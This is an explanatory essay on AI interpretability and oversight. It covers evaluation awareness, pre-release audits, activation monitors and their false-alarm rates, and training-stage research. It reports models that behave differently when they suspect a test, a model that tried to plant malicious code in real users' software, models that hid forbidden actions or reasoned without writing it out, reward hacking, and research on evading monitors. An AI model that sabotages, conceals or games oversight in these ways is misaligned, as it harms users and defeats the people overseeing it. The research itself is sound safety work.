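All these methods take more effort than asking a model questions and reading its answers. Behaviour tests may be enough if a model behaves the same way whether or not it expects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

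A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it may behave well for other reasons. But its good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. If the model almost always suspects a test, testers can't easily compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion.

Bad behaviour is hard to interpret too. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend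 treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous whether or not it sincerely believes they are.

Written reasoning helps testers less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

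### An audit before release

Developers have responded by adding interpretability tools to their audits. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used them to look for awareness of being tested that affected what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out the procedure:

1. An automated audit puts the model through many scenarios and keeps the transcripts.
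2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines what the model represented internally in each transcript.
3. A judge gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the tools found no awareness of a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the awareness has no connection to anything the model does. From 6 upwards, the evidence connects it to a particular choice.

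Anthropic reported the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures don't measure how often the models were aware of a test. A transcript in which Mythos 5.2 clearly recognised the test but did nothing differently would score no more than 5, so the true rate of awareness could be well above 43%. AISI's 96% is compatible with the 43% because it measures something broader, in different tests.

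cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In 43% of transcripts it apparently shaped a choice, but the model might have behaved better, worse or just differently. The judge also only reads a record of what happened. As with written reasoning about graders, the awareness may accompany a choice without causing it.

Researchers can measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by suppressing its representation of being tested and rerunning the test scenarios. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved more often. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on Google DeepMind's interpretability research, cites this work as a major influence. As in other steering experiments, the result is more convincing if suppressing an unrelated direction doesn't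 have the same effect.

Anthropic used the NLA in a similar way in its earlier audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and it helped to explain other unsafe behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the NLA on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents investigated the model from start to finish, and those with an NLA did better than those without. Some succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data. That would be useful to an auditor who has only the weights, although hidden behaviours in such test models can be easier to find than those that ordinary training produces.

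### Monitors after release

Audits cover only the situations auditors think of, so developers also monitor models in use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) describes monitoring as the part of oversight that comes between audits before release and investigations after an incident. A monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor should detect, and warns that many monitoring techniques are new and little understood.

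A white-box monitor also reads activations. It might run a probe or a persona vector at every token, or translate selected activations into text. False alarms matter more here than in an audit because the monitor checks so many conversations. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous. A probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

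Developers can pass the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to read. The combined system misses about 14 dangerous conversations, compared with five for the probe alone. These figures also assume that the two monitors make different mistakes. If the second monitor reads only text, it may dismiss dangerous conversations that the probe caught, because the model wrote nothing suspicious in them.

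### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they work together. In his December 2026 post, Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, and Anthropic needs to catch misaligned behaviour in training and in use and find out why it happened. Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

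Lindsey considers it tractable to translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. He doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they can catch problems that monitors reading only text would miss. The team also reports early progress in using AI agents to find the components behind misaligned behaviour, and continues basic research on how models represent and generalise what they learn.

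Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems where it can measure progress on today's models.

Failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't show that the model lacks one. The mechanism could be in the part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out, or it could be a backup mechanism that patching missed. Ruling it out would take what Hubinger calls worst-case transparency. A monitor that catches nine out of ten known kinds of misbehaviour can be very useful, but it gives little assurance about a kind that nobody has seen.

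### The case for complete understanding

Some researchers still think a complete explanation is possible. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on one because it misread early evidence. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated things, most famously an image classifier neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They attributed this to superposition and turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders to untangle the network before trying to explain it. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and was initially persuaded by this evidence, now thinks the network's own neurons are mostly understandable as they are.

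Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes this to design flaws that overloaded the later layers, and says weak tools made the problem worse. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and proposes using many AI agents to study how the neurons work together.

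If he is right, some of the problems with sparse autoencoders disappear. A model has only one set of neurons, so they don't vary with the random seed of a second network, and they omit nothing in the MLP layers.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can use it both for detection and for steering the model. In open-weight models, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge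 appeared to hide it instead of removing it, which a behaviour test alone could easily miss.

These results support the claim that single neurons are more informative than many researchers assumed, but they don't show that the neurons together explain a whole model. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive is interested in the research, which its title calls controversial.

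A neuron that is easy to describe may still be hard to predict. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that very few of their short rules for single weights in ordinary models held up on new text. Their result doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because weights are smaller units than neurons, but his claim needs an equally strict test.

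## Which stages are well covered and which are not

We can ask four questions about a model at any stage: what it contains, why those contents arose, whether anyone can predict them, and whether anyone can change them. The table below rates the published evidence on each question.

Each rating gives the largest scale at which someone has obtained a useful result. The standard is generous, because one result is enough even if the method often fails. "Frontier" means a leading company's own large model or, for data, a corpus of trillions of tokens. "Small" means language models trained on ordinary text, with up to a few tens of billions of weights. "Toy" means artificial tasks or networks with only a layer or two. "None" means no published experiment on the question. In the data row, the last three questions are about the effect of the data on a model.

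| Stage | What is there? | Why did it arise? | Can anyone predict it? | Can anyone change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Frontier | Small | Small | Small |
| Architecture | Small | Small | Toy | Small |
| Pretraining | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| Mid-training | Small | None | None | Small |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Frontier | Frontier | Small | Small |
| Preference training | Small | Small | Small | Small |
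| Reinforcement learning | Frontier | Small | Toy | Small |
| Finished model | Frontier | Small | Frontier | Frontier |

Half of the cells in the first column reach frontier scale, but only one cell in each of the other columns does. Explaining why things arise in fine-tuning is rated frontier because of OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which trained the model on narrow sets of bad advice. No comparable work explains what ordinary assistant training does to a model of that size.

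The frontier rating for predicting a finished model's behaviour doesn't depend on interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe a statistical method for forecasting rare harmful behaviour. A developer tries a limited number of prompts, estimates how likely each is to produce a harmful response, and looks at the highest probabilities. The highest probabilities rise predictably with the number of prompts, so the developer can extrapolate to up to 1,000 times as many, for example using a test with 10,000 prompts to estimate the risk from 10 million.

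### The weakest cells

Mid-training has the lowest ratings in the table. In SmolLM3, most of the rise in agreement with users' opinions happened at this stage, but nobody has shown which text caused it. Developers test which mid-training data improve benchmark scores, so they can predict some skills. The stage's two "none" ratings are for tendencies such as flattery and for what forms inside the network.

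*Physics of RL*, a study of a toy model, gives the clearest forecast of when reward-seeking will become dominant in reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Apollo Research has checked its framework for trait selection against real training pipelines, but it is easier to explain why a trait spread in a past run than to predict which will spread in the next.

Architecture has a "toy" rating for prediction because the evidence comes from one-layer models, which gained in-context learning once a design change let them form induction heads. At larger scales, designers can still be surprised. For example, the small trial runs for Steerling-8B did not show that its named and unnamed concepts would overlap so much.

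Preference training is slightly better covered. Barez and colleagues report a study that compared successive checkpoints from RLHF. The study counted a step as reward hacking if the reward rose while people would have judged the responses worse, and as collapse if reward and judged quality both fell. It then predicted future reward hacking with a formula based on the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the responses and how far the model had moved from its starting point. Given a random step that led to hacking and a random one that didn't, the formula ranked the first higher 82% of the time. A developer could use such a formula to choose which checkpoints to examine, but it would make too many mistakes to be the only reason for stopping a run.

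The "small" rating for predicting pretraining is also generous, because the forecasts of memorisation weren't good enough to use and the forecasts of new abilities extended only to slightly larger models.

### How many people work on each stage

The ratings show how advanced the best work is, not how much work there is. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough figures for the amount of work in the year to November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into research areas and estimates the number of full-time staff in each. The table assigns each area to the stage it mainly concerns.

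| Area | Main stage | Staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Finished model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | Finished model | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts, including probes | Finished model | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering, or steering | Finished model | 20–100 | 15 |
| Data attribution | Data and training | 30–60 | 12 |
| Learning dynamics | Pretraining | 10–50 | 14 |
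| Data filtering | Data | 10–50 | 4 |
| Model diffing | Fine-tuning | 10–30 | 9 |

The four areas that mostly study finished models have 103 outputs, and the other four have 39. No area covers the internals of language models during reinforcement learning. The area called "RL safety" has 20 to 70 staff, but most of its 11 outputs are about designing rewards or making agents more robust.

These categories overlap. Minder and colleagues' study of false positives in crosscoders appears under both sparse coding and model diffing. *Embryology of a Language Model* appears under the geometry of representations, though its title suggests it belongs with learning dynamics. The "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability areas have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff, so adding their staff estimates would probably count the same people twice.

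The numbers are also approximate. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Its main list has 14 outputs for learning dynamics, but the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's web page *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists 12. One reader found that an early version of another entry paired real links with invented titles. These problems would not close a gap of more than two to one, but they make small differences between areas meaningless.

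A survey of the wider field found an even larger imbalance. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 31% of the papers concerned concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), and 18% concerned feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Only 2%, about 12 papers, concerned data attribution.

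A paper could count under several of these topics. The team reported no figure for research on how models learn, and it searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable", so it would have missed studies of training that didn't use them. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time. At that error rate, the true share for data attribution could easily be half or double the reported 2%, but it would still be far below 31%.

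### Progress since 2022

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger judged how much progress researchers had made towards each of his eight levels, and his judgements are a useful baseline.

| Level | Progress in 2022, according to Hubinger | Evidence now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain most important parts of a model | The most progress of any level | Partial, at frontier scale |
| 2. Explain the important changes in training | Less than level 1, but meaningful | Partial, in small models |
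| 3. Train on a tool's output without spoiling the tool | "Essentially nonexistent" | Some successes and some failures |
| 4. Check a whole model that isn't deceptive | "Few and far between" | Audits find some hidden behaviours |
| 5. Explain why such whole-model properties arose | None described | No reliable method |
| 6–8. Prevent bad reasoning reliably, or detect and remove deception | None described | No reliable method |

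Hubinger thought that more researchers using the same techniques might be enough for level 1, at least for individual important models. The field has grown much larger since then, but circuit tracing has given satisfying explanations for only a minority of prompts, and Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Cammarata would reply that researchers were using the wrong units.

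Level 3 has changed the most. Researchers now train models on the output of transparency tools to see what goes wrong, as Hubinger suggested. Arb Research lists one paper on whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, and another that, according to its title, found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion. Goodfire's hallucination probe is encouraging because it still worked after being used in training.

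Most of the progress on level 4 has come directly from auditing games, not through level 3 as Hubinger expected. The audits work best on behaviours that researchers planted by narrow fine-tuning, and much less well after more realistic training. They are still far from checking everything in a model, even a non-deceptive one.

### The case against fixing it in post

Biderman and colleagues argue that when a model behaves badly, AI developers usually ask what further training would stop it, and rarely ask why it developed the behaviour. They compare this to film-makers who "fix it in post", leaving a problem during a shoot and correcting it in post-production to save money.

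OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". The company responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not make the model less biased. Safety training can be similarly superficial. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it, and users can sometimes bypass it by asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

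Biderman and colleagues want a science of how training produces behaviour, and they propose three increasingly hard tests of progress. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before its training ends, then change course during training if they predict a bad outcome, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. A theory that helped with none of these would be of little use, but passing a test wouldn't prove that researchers understood the process, since they could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs.

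The Pythia paper reports a prediction, made before any experiments were run, that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The first results suggested that the order of the training text made no difference, but later studies with better methods found that the prediction was right.

Design is much further off. Suppose a developer wants the share of women an image generator draws in each profession to match official employment statistics. Training on pictures with those proportions isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method gives the desired result.

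They discuss four opposing views:

- Engineering is enough. Developers have made enormous progress through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs, without much theory. Biderman and colleagues accept this, but reply that a repair that works at one scale may not work at the next, and that without a theory nobody can see failures coming.
- Neural networks are too complex, or their training too random, for a useful theory. The reply is that partial theories already work. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and computing power, predict the loss of large models quite well. Physicists also have good statistical theories of highly random processes.
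- AI systems can do the research, and people needn't understand the results as long as the models get better. Biderman and colleagues answer that this would replace one black box with another. Their objection is to research that nobody understands, though, and not to automation itself. AI agents could also take on the repetitive work of analysing hundreds of checkpoints, which would help the kind of research they want.
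- Reducing harm now matters more than a deeper understanding later. People are already using these models, so developers have to work with the models they have.

The last view is the most convincing. If a released assistant starts encouraging delusions, its developer needs a fix within a week, and a study of pretraining would take months. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term repairs are often necessary, but they object that the same failures keep returning and that repairing finished models doesn't lead to designs that would prevent them.

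The filtering experiments suggest that prevention during pretraining is most promising for specialised knowledge. There is much less evidence that a developer could prevent general tendencies such as flattery or dishonesty at that stage, so work on later stages remains necessary.

Studying finished models can also help explain training. Researchers could trace how a network's method for modular addition developed across earlier checkpoints only because they had first worked out that method in the finished network. The case for more research on training is therefore about the balance between the two, and with 103 outputs on finished models and 39 on training, that balance could shift toward training.

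### A loop for intervening during training

Changing course during a run is the second of the tests that Biderman and colleagues propose. Barez and colleagues describe how a developer might do it in four steps. Here they are with a made-up example, in which a developer is fine-tuning an assistant and wants to keep it from becoming sycophantic:

1. Monitor something at every checkpoint. The developer measures how far the model has moved along a "sycophancy" persona vector.
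2. Set an acceptable range in advance, and decide what to do if the model leaves it. The developer allows a movement of up to 1.5 units.
3. Intervene if the model leaves the range. Checkpoint 12 reaches 1.9, so the developer returns to checkpoint 11, removes the examples that score highest for flattery, and resumes training.
4. Check again, both straight away and at later checkpoints. The developer also tests whether the assistant drops correct answers when users object, in case the model has become more sycophantic in a way the vector doesn't capture.

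Setting the range in advance matters because a developer who sees a bad reading late in an expensive run will be tempted to call it acceptable. Other interventions include changing the data mix, altering the architecture or adding a penalty to the loss.

Barez and colleagues report that no published system runs this whole loop at scale. Persona vectors come closest, since researchers have used them for each step during fine-tuning. For pretraining, only separate pieces exist, such as data filters and gradient routing.

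One obstacle is false alarms. The best monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 2% of safe checkpoints. If a run has 100 safe checkpoints and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a developer would still need a second test before acting on an alarm. Going back also delays training. Olmo 3's larger base model took about 47 days to produce, so losing a week would have added about 15% to the schedule.

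An alarm may also come too late, as that monitor seldom gave an early warning. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which poor data left permanent weaknesses only when the model saw it early in training. If dangerous traits work the same way, replacing the data after an alarm won't undo the harm, and the developer will have to return to a checkpoint from before the trait began to form.

Changing the order of the training data may make a model easier to repair later. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, a model that learned one task before another stored them in separable circuits, and later training to refuse one of the tasks was more precise. To use this, a developer would have to know which tasks to separate before training began.

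### Why coverage is uneven

Outsiders can't study material that companies don't release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and how people use their models and what effects this has. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about the data behind their models.

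A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses about how it builds its models. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for this disclosure as the rest. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, came in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

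Researchers who want to study the most capable open models usually have to start from the final weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open models and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. More complete releases exist, such as the Swiss model Apertus.

Access can't be the whole explanation, though. Pythia's data and checkpoints have been public since 2023, but learning dynamics is still a small area. Biderman and colleagues say researchers studying gender bias have yet to build on Pythia and a similar set of models, although both were suitable for studying where bias comes from.

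Cost explains more of the pattern. To show that some part of the data caused a behaviour, researchers usually have to train a model with it and another without it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Repeating one of those runs with 32 billion weights and 5.9 trillion tokens, about the scale of the larger Olmo 3, would take

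(32 / 6.9) × (5,900 / 550) ≈ 50 times as much compute

A comparison needs at least two such runs, and more to measure how much results vary by chance. By contrast, a small team can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model many times, which is probably why supervised fine-tuning is the best-covered stage in the table after the finished model.

Analyzing a model throughout training also takes more work than analyzing the finished model, which a researcher can study with one sparse autoencoder. Following its features through training requires collecting activations from dozens of checkpoints and matching features between them.

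The third likely cause is demand. Biderman and colleagues believe that companies' production needs and fears about advanced AI have pushed mechanistic interpretability towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. Companies can use such explanations to reassure customers or investigate complaints.

A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues partly supports this. Asked about a recent project, 58.8% said they wanted to increase trust and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations, so the demand seems to come more from people who build and use models than from the law. Understanding patterns in data was as common a goal as increasing trust. That is closer to what Biderman and colleagues have in mind, though it needn't involve studying training.

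Convenience also matters. About half of the respondents chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. This favors tools that run on any downloaded model over tools that need the training data and a full set of checkpoints. The sample was small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer.

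### What laboratories may not publish

Companies that train models are best placed to study training, because they have the checkpoints they saved, the training data and the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and they can test changes on real runs. Some of the gaps in the table may therefore exist only because these companies have not published their research.

There are signs that laboratories use methods they haven't fully described in public. Biderman and colleagues say that laboratories compare a training run's early loss with the loss that scaling laws predict, and use any difference to catch problems. This is the first half of the intervention loop, applied to loss instead of behaviour. But they know of no clear public account of the practice and rely on private conversations. Barez and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable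 open-weight models, and that OpenAI hasn't fully explained how it achieved this.

Companies also publish some results in documents that a count of papers would miss. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, which can run to 60 pages. Anthropic's evidence about grader awareness during reinforcement learning also came from system cards. System cards usually report results without the data or checkpoints others would need to reproduce them.

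It is hard to say how much unpublished work there is on monitoring training runs. Companies have good reasons to monitor their runs closely, because a failed run wastes a great deal of money, and to keep their methods private, because anything that predicts or improves training is valuable to competitors. But private methods haven't prevented some conspicuous failures. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and had to withdraw it, so its monitoring at the time either missed the problem or didn't lead anyone to stop the release.

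Unpublished work is also of little use to anyone outside the company. An auditor can't rely on a monitor without knowing its error rates, and other researchers can't find mistakes in work they can't see. For example, outsiders can repeat the o3 experiment on reward-seeking only on other models.
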